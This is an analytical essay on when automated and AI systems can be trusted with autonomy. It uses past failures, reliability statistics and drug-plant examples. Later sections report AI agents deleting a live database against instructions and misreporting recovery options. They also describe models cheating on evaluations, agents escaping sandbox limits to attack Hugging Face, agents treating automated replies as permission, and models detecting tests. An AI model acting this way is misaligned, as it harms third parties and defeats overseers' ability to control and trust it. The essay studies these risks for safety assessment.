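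On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, worked out the problem and told the crew to switch off power to the control that MCAS was moving, which allowed them to land safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had switched off the power.

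The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false reading on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX set off MCAS four times in about six minutes, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later.

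Some critics blamed the airlines' maintenance and the pilots' skill. The first Lion Air flight gives this argument some support, because its crew recovered. But that crew had a third pilot who was free to think while the other two fought the controls, so the recovery is weak evidence that an aircraft designed for two pilots was safe. The captains of both flights that crashed also had more than 5,000 hours on 737s.

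### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, ran from 2015 to 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, published its report in July 2023.

The scheme compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with their income in tax records. The welfare rules used earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total, so the system divided that total evenly across fortnights. If the person did not supply better evidence, the system could calculate a debt from those averages, largely without staff looking at the case.

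Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other half and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. The system spreads the A$26,000 on her tax record evenly over the whole year, which comes to A$1,000 a fortnight. It then counts A$1,000 as undeclared income for each fortnight she claimed benefits, and bills her for benefits to which she was entitled.

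The agency had used the same kind of data-matching for years, but mainly to choose cases for staff to investigate. Staff could ask an employer for pay records before deciding whether anyone owed money. That experience showed that it was reasonable to ask questions about a mismatch, but not that the average could prove a debt.

Robodebt removed most of the investigation and left recipients to disprove the debts it calculated, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The agency went from contacting about 20,000 people a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Lawyers in the responsible department had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow this use of averaging, but the scheme went ahead. From 2017, tribunal members ruled against debts based on averages alone. The government did not appeal, but it kept using the method for more than two years.

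When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected roughly A$750 million of that. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after being pursued for debts under the scheme.

### An AI agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. The agent wrote and ran code from instructions in ordinary English. It could also run commands on the application's live database without asking him first.

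Lemkin had little evidence that the agent could be trusted with access to the live database. He had been using it for just over a week, and by his account it had already invented data and misreported test results. He had told it in writing to make no further changes without his permission. That instruction was the only thing protecting the database, because at the time Replit did not automatically separate an application's live data from the copy used for development.

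The agent deleted the live data anyway. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin asked whether he could restore it, and the agent wrongly said he could not. He tried and succeeded, so the lasting harm was small.

Lemkin described these events in public posts as they happened, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and apologised. No independent body has published an investigation, so this is the weakest record of the five. Nobody has established why the agent carried out the deletion. When Lemkin asked, it produced an explanation that included a claim that it had panicked, but such explanations are unreliable.

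### Which lessons carry over to AI?

The most useful lesson is that replacing an independent check with software can let through errors that the check used to catch. This happened when AECL replaced interlocks with software and when Australia replaced investigators with a calculation. The lesson applies equally to a trained model because it does not depend on how the software works.

None of the first four systems learned while in use. Robodebt's arithmetic always gave the same answer for the same inputs, but that answer was wrong for anyone whose income varied. So a rule requiring models to be static and deterministic, like the one in the EU's draft Annex 22, would not by itself have prevented any of these four failures.

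A learned model is usually harder to repair than the software in these cases. Hager found the exact sequence of keys that triggered the Therac-25's fault, and AECL could then find the lines of code responsible. Knight's investigators identified the server and the function. A learned model usually has no specific lines of code to correct. Retraining may remove the behaviour in the tested examples but leave it in others, and the people responsible may not be able to tell.

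A language-model agent can also take actions that nobody listed in advance. The only dangerous thing MCAS could do was move the nose down, so its designers could in principle have examined every way that might happen. An agent with general access to a database can do anything the database permits. Defining an AI agent's authority is therefore probably harder than the older cases suggest.

Knight's router could not recognise that 19,000 trades for one order was absurd, and Robodebt could not consider whether a person had lost her job. A capable AI model might notice either problem. That is a reason to use one as an additional check, but a poor reason to remove the existing checks, since the agent in the Replit case disobeyed a plain instruction.

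### Was there a common cause?

There are five obvious candidates, and they fit the cases to different degrees:

| | Therac-25 | Knight Capital | MCAS | Robodebt | Replit agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Generally weak competence** | No; most treatments went normally | No; seven of eight servers worked | Unclear; it failed on false sensor data | Yes, for people with uneven incomes | Probably |
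| **Authority wider than the evidence** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Single point of failure** | Yes, the software | Yes, the router | Yes, one sensor | Partly | Yes, access to live data |
| **Too fast for people to stop** | Each dose, but not the series | Partly; it ran for 45 minutes | Nearly | No | Yes |
| **Ignored warnings** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some |

Weak competence only partly explains these failures. All five systems made serious errors, but at least two worked properly nearly all the time. The Tyler centre treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident. Those treatments were evidence of how the system performed in ordinary use, but they provided very little evidence of what would happen when an experienced operator corrected a mistake quickly.

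Speed clearly mattered at Knight, although people had 45 minutes to disconnect the router but lacked clear instructions about when to do so. Speed mattered much less in Robodebt, which continued for years in public view. The Therac-25 delivered each overdose in moments, but 20 months passed between the first overdose and the FDA's notice that hospitals should stop using the machine for routine treatment.

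The hypothetical drug plant is more like these slow cases than like Knight. It releases about 19 batches a week, so in 45 minutes faulty release software would probably let out one batch at most. But if the software missed every defective batch and nobody noticed for 20 months, about 33 defective batches would reach patients. A fast emergency stop would be of little use without a way to detect the problem.

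Warnings were ignored in every case, though hindsight makes them look clearer than they were. Knight's 97 emails look damning now, but staff received messages of that type that were not meant as alerts, and the SEC does not say how many were harmless. The Therac-25's operators had learned from experience that error messages rarely mattered. AECL, Boeing and the Australian government are harder to excuse because they had specific warnings about the features that later caused harm. Their failure to act turned what might have been one error in each case into a series.

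The remaining explanation, that each system had more authority than the evidence supported, fits all five cases. It may fit too easily, because after any accident someone can name a condition that nobody tested. Criticising people for this is fair only if they could have seen the gap beforehand, and mostly they could. AECL stated in its analysis that it had excluded programming errors, Boeing had the ten-second result, and Australian officials had the legal advice. Knight knew that it had left old code on its servers and could have tested it. Lemkin had already seen the agent disregard what he wanted.

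Excessive authority only partly explains why the errors did so much damage. The Therac-20 had the same fault as the Therac-25, and its software also gave wrong commands, but an independent circuit prevented the beam from coming on. The most plausible explanation is that an organisation trusted a system in conditions where nobody had shown that it worked, and that no independent safeguard prevented its errors from causing harm. Leveson and Turner would probably consider even this too simple. They argue that accidents usually have several technical, human and organisational causes, and that naming only one encourages people to fix the last fault and wait for the next.

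All five cases were also chosen because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often automation fails. Many other systems may have had a single point of failure, wide authority and unread warnings without causing serious harm, but those systems do not get public inquiries. To estimate how much these features raise the risk, we would need to know how common they are among systems that worked. The five cases include only one such comparison, between the Therac-25 and the Therac-20.

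Failures also go unreported. When the Therac-25 accidents happened, US rules required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. A later government study, cited by Leveson and Turner, found that the FDA heard about fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

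## How can competence be shown before control is handed over?

An organisation can show that a system is competent by testing it on enough cases like those it will face. Testing for rare and dangerous errors often takes more cases than the organisation will see in years. The Tyler cancer centre treated about 500 patients with its Therac-25 before the first accident there, but a short calculation shows that this record was very little evidence that the machine was safe.

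### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at random with probability p each time it does a task. The chance that it gets through n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n successes in a row, the question is how high p could be before such a clean record became implausible. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). By this rule, Tyler's 500 patients could rule out only an overdose rate above about 1 in 170.

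At the hypothetical drug plant, 20 of the 1,000 batches made each year are defective. Suppose the plant wants to show that its release system misses fewer than 1 in 100 defective batches. The 980 sound batches don't help, because they contain no defects to miss. The plant needs about 300 defective batches without a miss, which takes 15 years at 20 a year. If the system misses one, the requirement rises to about 470 defective batches, or nearly 24 years.

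A one-year trial with 20 defective batches would show very little about how often the system misses them. Even if it caught all 20, its miss rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A system that misses 5% of defective batches would have a 36% chance of catching all 20.

The plant would learn much faster about the opposite error, holding back sound batches, because it has 980 chances a year to observe it. A manager who relaxes the checks after a good year may therefore be reacting mostly to evidence about the error that costs money, rather than the one that injures patients.

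The rule doesn't account for anything else the plant's staff know, such as how the software works and how it has performed elsewhere. That knowledge can justify a shorter test only if it is correct, and AECL's engineers wrongly thought they understood their software. The plant could instead choose an easier target, such as doing better than its present reviewers. If they miss 1 defective batch in 20, the system would show that it does better by catching about 60 defective batches without a miss, which is three years' worth. Draft Annex 22 sets a target of this kind.

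### Getting the evidence sooner

The quickest method is to test the agent on defects created on purpose. The plant could take 300 old batch records, change a temperature in one, delete a cleaning check in another, and mix them with records of sound batches. The test would take weeks. It assumes that planted defects are as hard to spot as real ones, and people can plant only the kinds of defect they have thought of. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, can widen the range of tests a little. It lists ways the agent itself may fail, including omitting a step, doing steps in the wrong order, mishandling conflicting evidence and not reporting uncertainty. A tester could design cases to provoke each of these failures.

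Simulation allows far more trials than a real reactor, including faults that would be too dangerous to create in one. But a simulator contains only the chemistry its builders put into it. In a project by Google and Molecule.one, an AI system planned 384 experiments for a robotic laboratory, and chemists adjusted the plan before the robots began. The intended reaction did not happen, and the chemists then found that two ingredients used in nearly all the experiments were incompatible. Neither they nor the AI system had noticed this earlier, according to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. A simulator built from the same knowledge would probably not have revealed the problem either.

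Those experiments also illustrate that the rule of three requires independent trials. When 384 experiments share the same bad pair of ingredients, they provide little more evidence than one. Likewise, 300 planted defects made from the same few templates provide far less evidence than 300 independent trials.

The plant can avoid doubts about realism by running the system alongside its reviewers on every real batch, without the power to release any. This alone saves no time, because the plant still gets only 20 defective batches a year. The plant could also test the system on 15 years of archived records, which might include close to 300 defective batches. This test assumes that the manufacturing process has not changed much. It also treats the past reviewers' decisions as the right answers, so it can show whether the system catches the defects that people catch, but gives little evidence about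 the defects that people miss.

Pooling data from 15 similar plants would provide 300 defective batches in a single year. This assumes that the system works equally well at all of them, which was false for the deviation-rating tool at the packaging site. If the system caught every defective batch at 14 plants but missed 3 of the 20 at the last one, the pooled miss rate would be 1%, even though the rate at that plant was 15%.

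The best approach is probably to use several of these methods and compare the results. If the system catches 299 of 300 planted defects but only 14 of the 20 real ones found during parallel running, the planted defects were too easy.

### Errors in long chains of steps

So far, each release decision has counted as one trial, but an AI agent would reach it through many steps, such as finding the right specification, fetching the laboratory results, converting units and comparing each value with its limit. If a review takes 50 steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Over a year of 1,000 batches, nearly 400 reviews would contain at least one mistake.

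For 99% of reviews to be free of mistakes, each step would have to succeed about 99.98% of the time. By the rule of three, showing that rate takes about 15,000 trials of each step without a failure. For a step that occurs once per batch, that would again take 15 years.

This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. Real agents sometimes fix their mistakes, which helps. But *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that one wrong step makes the next roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. For a given average error rate, this bunches the errors together, so slightly more runs are perfect and the runs that go wrong tend to contain more errors. If 1% of all steps are wrong and a mistake makes the next step 12 times more likely to be wrong, about 64% of 50-step runs are free of errors, compared with 60%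 if the errors were independent.

Mukherjee's *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (September 2026) describes a chemistry agent that was checking whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts. The agent made a small mistake and kept going. Mukherjee worries about wrong answers becoming the basis for the next decision, because they can affect which tools the agent uses and what evidence it looks at.

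*Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a simpler failure step by step. An agent had to look up a compound's identifier in PubChem, a public chemical database, use it to get the compound's formula, and then calculate how much of the compound's mass came from one element. The agent found an identifier but kept searching for more information about it and never moved on to the formula. The paper proposes a competing type of agent, so the example may have been chosen to show the usual type doing badly.

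Checks between steps help only if the agent acts on the results. *Crucible* (2026) tested 14 models on chemistry research tasks, seven of which had no solution. In 90 of 98 attempts at these seven, the agents submitted a molecule anyway, sometimes after stating that a constraint "cannot be satisfied". In another task, a tool's report showed a problem with the molecular formula of an agent's candidate, but the agent still ranked it ahead of all others, including one with the correct formula.

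Inspecting the end of a run is also a poor way to find what went wrong. In LongRCA, a collection of failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) discusses, the root cause lay a median of 48 steps before the end, and the best method picked the exact step only 13.2% of the time. It would make more sense for the plant to test intermediate results directly, using records for which it already has the correct specification, units and limits. *DISCERN* (2026) similarly uses 203 life-science tasks to test separately whether agents can handle data, analyse it and draw justified hypotheses from it, because a mistake in handling the data can invalidate everything after it.

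### What time horizons say about reliability

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Its researchers estimate how long each of more than a hundred tasks takes a human expert, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates.

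The length of task an AI system can complete can depend heavily on the success rate required. In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about 14 hours 30 minutes. For an 80% chance, the tasks had to be roughly a fourteenth as long, at about 1 hour 3 minutes. METR corrected a mistake in its method the next month, so the exact values have changed. Comparisons are harder for stronger models because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks.

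Even 80% is far too low for batch release. If METR's curve for Opus 4.6 kept its shape, the horizon at 99% would be about nine seconds. This is a rough extrapolation. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that the curve's shape is wrong in places. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that took 2 minutes. The extrapolation does at least show that a horizon of many hours is little evidence of high reliability.

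The time horizon also doesn't show whether failures are random. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and varied on the rest. Rerunning the model or taking a majority vote across runs would help only with the last group. In the plant, a type of defect that the system never recognises would get through however many times the system checked.

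The estimates are uncertain even at 50%. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that systematic errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though their doubling time hardly changed. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored the model's attempts to cheat, which included extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

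Most of METR's tasks involve software, and METR designs them so that a computer can mark the answers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed on the company's own research tasks, which are less tidy. By October, agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The type of work mattered as much as its length. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code to serve models to users. Naam (2026) uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in real jobs. That seems right about reliability on messy work, although METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real ones.

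METR tried to reduce this problem by using longer and more open-ended tasks in its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Scale AI found a similar pattern in drug discovery, where agents did best on short, well-defined questions with a few clear steps.

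Time horizons help show how fast AI is improving, but they are a poor basis for deciding what a particular system may do. A drug plant would need to know how often the system succeeds at the plant's own task, and whether that rate meets the reliability the plant requires.

### Why a score may not transfer

An unchanged model can perform worse at a new site. The patients or materials may differ, or the staff may record the same event in different words. The model may also have learned to rely on a clue that exists only where it was trained.

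Epic, a large US supplier of hospital records software, sold hospitals a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale that measures how often a model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an accuracy of 0.63. At one of the alert settings Epic recommended, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

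Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model to the hospital, as customers were supposed to. If tuning matters that much, a hospital could not have relied on Epic's published figures before tuning the model. The news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own data first. Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested the original model at nine hospitals in one network and found scores from 0.55 to 0.73, so even hospitals under the same management could not assume the same result.

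*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) found that much of the model's apparent skill came from signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis. The model scored 0.62 on predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When the study also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, the score fell to about 0.5.

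A release system could fail in the same way. The archived batch records it learns from may contain traces of a reviewer's suspicions, such as a request to repeat a test. A system that relied on these traces would do well on the archive and during parallel running, because the records in both would include them. The traces would disappear once the plant let the system release batches alone. The plant can test for this by removing everything reviewers added to the records and checking whether the system still finds the defects.

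The share of warnings that are correct can change even when the model works equally well, because it also depends on how common defects are. Suppose the system catches 95% of defective batches and wrongly holds 2% of sound ones. At the plant, it would hold 19 defective batches and about 20 sound ones a year, so nearly half its warnings would be correct. At a sister plant with 2 defective batches per 1,000, about 1 warning in 11 would be correct.

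### Systems that have earned autonomy

Some automated systems have passed tests like these and now make medical or driving decisions without a person approving each one.

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood sugar, but too much insulin can kill them. A closed-loop system reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts an insulin pump automatically, though the wearer usually still has to enter meals. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown and colleagues (2019) gave 112 people a closed-loop system called Control-IQ and 56 people a pump and sensor without the automatic control. The Control-IQ group's time in the target blood sugar range rose from 61% to 71%, while the other group's stayed at 59%. Nobody in either group had an episode of severe low blood sugar.

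But 112 people for six months is only 56 patient-years. By the rule of three, the true rate of severe episodes could have been as high as about 5 per 100 patient-years. Graham and colleagues (2024) followed roughly 3,000 users in a study by Tandem, the pump's manufacturer, and found about 10 per 100 patient-years among adults. This is higher than expected from the trial, perhaps because people in trials get closer support. It is still about a third of the rate in earlier data on adults with type 1 diabetes, although a comparison with historical data is weaker evidence than a randomised one.

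In 2024 Tandem recalled a phone app for its insulin pump because the app kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery, a failure that perfect dosing software would not have prevented. The FDA's notice listed 224 reported injuries.

Screening for diabetic eye disease involves a single decision, whether to send the patient to a specialist. Abràmoff and colleagues' *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018) tested IDx-DR, a system that gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images, on photographs taken by staff at ten clinics. Before the trial, the researchers required it to catch more than 85% of cases and correctly clear more than 82.5% of patients without the disease. Among 819 patients, it achieved 87.2% and 90.7%, measured against a specialist reading centre that used better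 images. The FDA authorised it in 2018.

A system that misses about one case in eight may still be good enough to work alone. In earlier studies, eye doctors examining patients directly missed between roughly a quarter and two-thirds of cases by a similar standard. Many patients also never get an eye examination. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either AI screening at their regular clinic or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group.

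These results don't carry over to every product of the same type. Lee and colleagues (2021) tested seven eye-screening algorithms on images from 23,724 US veterans, and the share of cases they detected ranged from 51% to 86%. Beede and colleagues (2020) reported that Google's system rejected about a fifth of the images taken in clinics in Thailand as too poor to read, partly because nurses had to take them in badly lit rooms.

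Driverless cars have the most data. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, tested its cars for years with a person at the wheel before removing the driver. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death. Waymo's later figures, covering 127 million miles through September 2025, show a 91% reduction. Outsiders can check the number of crashes because companies must report them to the US road safety regulator, but Waymo supplies the mileage and chose how to estimate the human crash rate. A joint study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, which provides a partial check, found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

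The data are much weaker evidence about deaths, which are far rarer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as US drivers, whose rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the same figure. Waymo's 127 million miles are less than half that distance.

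Crash rates can also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that the company's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times. None of these incidents had injured a child, so the favourable injury statistics did not reveal the problem.

Each of the three systems does a narrow task, and researchers had measured how well people did it, so nobody had to argue about whether an imperfect machine could be good enough. The people responsible also kept collecting data after release, which exposed problems with the pump's battery and with school buses. However, most of the evidence in each case came from the developer, and the independent checks were much smaller.

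Batch release is also a narrow task, and the plant could measure how well its reviewers catch defects by planting some among the batches they check. Follow-up would be much harder because a defective batch may go unnoticed for months, whereas an insulin pump gets a new glucose reading within minutes of each dose and a crash is usually obvious at once. To get comparable evidence, the plant would have to keep samples of released batches and retest some more thoroughly than it does now. With only 20 defective batches in 1,000, a random sample of 50 would contain one on average, and fewer once the system had removed some.

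## Does a competent system also have to be aligned?

A system that does a task well is safe to leave alone only if it does the task the same way when nobody is checking, and a competence test can't fully establish that. This hardly matters for some systems, such as a fixed model that grades photographs of tablets, which has almost no way of behaving differently when people stop watching. But in 2026 several AI agents exceeded their permissions, some of them during tests meant to measure their competence.

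### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Organisations have long faced the same question about people. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions because one expects them to do something important, whether or not anyone can monitor or control them. Their model lists three qualities that make a person seem trustworthy. *Ability* is skill in a particular domain, so a firm may trust an analyst with its data but not with an important customer. *Benevolence* is wanting to do good to the person who is trusting, apart from any profit motive. *Integrity* is keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Someone can have one of these qualities without the others, so a well-meaning mentor who doesn't understand the company can still damage an employee's career.

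Ability corresponds to competence, and alignment roughly covers benevolence and integrity. Pursuing what the principals intend resembles benevolence, and staying within the permitted scope resembles integrity. The match is loose, since software can serve a drug plant well without any attachment to the people in it. The model also describes when people trust someone, which may differ from when they should. The owner of Purolea, for example, evidently considered her AI agent very capable.

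Mayer and colleagues argue that predictable behaviour is not enough for trust, partly because outside controls may be producing it. An employee who is honest only because the manager checks the till can be relied on only while the checks continue. Similarly, an AI system's good record justifies more autonomy only if its good behaviour didn't depend on the checks that the organisation is about to remove.

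Larger samples do not solve this. If the hypothetical plant's release system catches all 300 planted defects, the rule of three puts its miss rate below 1% for batches like those in the test. If the system behaves differently on batches that nobody checks, the result does not apply to them, and planting 3,000 defects would not change that. Re-examining batches chosen at random after the system has made its decision would help more, because the system could not treat those batches differently.

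### Scattered errors and systematic errors

An incompetent system tends to make scattered mistakes, while a competent system with the wrong objective repeats the same mistake wherever it serves that objective. Suppose the plant trains its release system by rewarding it for every batch that ships on time and penalising it when a reviewer overrules it. Of the 20 defective batches a year, 12 are obviously bad and 8 are borderline, with an impurity barely over its limit. Reviewers overrule the system if it passes an obviously bad batch but usually accept its decision on a borderline one. Passing a borderline batch therefore earns more reward than holding it, and the system learns to pass all the borderline batches.

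By contrast, a careless system that gets a random 1% of all batches wrong makes 10 mistakes a year. In almost all of them it holds back a sound batch, because almost all batches are sound. It releases a defective batch about once every five years. The system trained for throughput makes 8 mistakes a year, so it is slightly more accurate (99.2% versus 99%), but in each mistake it releases a defective batch to patients.

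The plant would also struggle to notice these errors. A second copy of the system would approve the same 8 batches, and training has steered the errors towards cases where reviewers are least likely to object. It's fair to blame the plant for rewarding the wrong thing, but greater capability would not fix the problem and might make the system better at finding defective batches that reviewers will accept.

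*Reward hacking* means completing a task in an unintended way that earns more reward. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a well-known example from a boat-racing game, in which an agent learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

### Cheating on the tests

Reward hacking can also make a competence test unreliable. When METR (2026) measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a method the task disallowed.

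The 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but the range was wide (13 to 11,400 hours) because METR then had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, had the same problem with its cybersecurity tests. It defines cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve a task's goal. All five models it tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes tried to cheat, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When AISI asked afterwards, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.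 AISI's US government counterpart, CAISI, has also found that agents can use their tools to cheat.

These rates probably don't carry over to reading batch records, because a task that asks a model to break into software rewards finding clever ways around rules, and METR notes that the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. But the measurement problem does carry over. If the plant tests an agent on archived batches and the reviewers' decisions are in the same files, the agent may look them up. It would then score 300 out of 300 without judging any of the batches. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that such a model appears to have a capability when it has only exploited the test. So the plant needs some evidence that the agent is aligned to measure its competence.

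### Agents that exceeded their scope

The most serious case of 2026 began in July, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets.

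Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' actions. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks with no legitimate solution. They were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could make a false solution pass. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope, but most of those active on the board at the time still took part. According to OpenAI, some refused.

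The misbehaviour was concentrated in the 198 of 898 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved, which made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. A trial on solvable tasks might have given little warning. At the drug plant, the closest equivalent to an impossible task is a batch that narrowly fails its specification while a hospital is waiting for it, so the plant's tests should include many of those.

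OpenAI also found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced them. It believes this may have contributed to the attack. If so, the model went wrong in much the same way as the plant's throughput system. The model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI later tested it with ChatGPT's surrounding instructions and software. This is reassuring about ordinary use of ChatGPT, but it also shows that a model's behaviour in one setting can be a very poor guide to its behaviour in another.

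AISI also had an incident that month, in which it found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 test runs. It traced most of them to one sustained line of activity by a single agent, which used Anthropic's model Mythos 5. Anthropic had four other incidents in its cybersecurity tests, but these are weaker evidence of misalignment. According to Anthropic, the model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had made this false. An agent may be mistaken rather than disobedient if it attacks a target that it has good reason to think is simulated.

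In September, AISI reported on tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulations with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off. Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own runs and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly what was in scope, Astra occasionally attacked other targets.

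Astra often asked for permission before acting, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A plant that relies on an agent to ask before acting would therefore need a person to answer and an agent that treats anything short of a clear yes as a no.

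OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nevertheless describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Both findings could be right, because OpenAI's simulation covered everyday work while AISI was looking for a particular kind of failure. Completing an attack also takes skill, so part of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% may reflect greater competence rather than worse alignment. AISI's type of test is more relevant to a drug plant, because a lower average rate of misbehaviour offers little reassurance if the remaining cases are the dangerous ones.

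At about the same time, OpenAI suspended the launch of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because existing protections might not be enough for it, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. If that is correct, OpenAI held back a very capable model for a reason other than lack of competence.

### Knowing that it is a test

According to AISI, the main limitation of its Astra results is that the model may have behaved differently after detecting signs of a simulation. METR likewise saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. Such awareness might make a model look safer than it is, if it follows the rules more carefully because it is being graded, or more dangerous, if it breaks them more freely because nothing real is at stake.

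Software doesn't need to be intelligent to behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a trained model could learn similar behaviour without anyone intending it, because training rewards whatever scores well under test conditions.

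### Where does alignment start to matter?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from general-purpose models doing open-ended work, much of it hacking, so it may not apply to narrow systems such as a camera that grades tablets.

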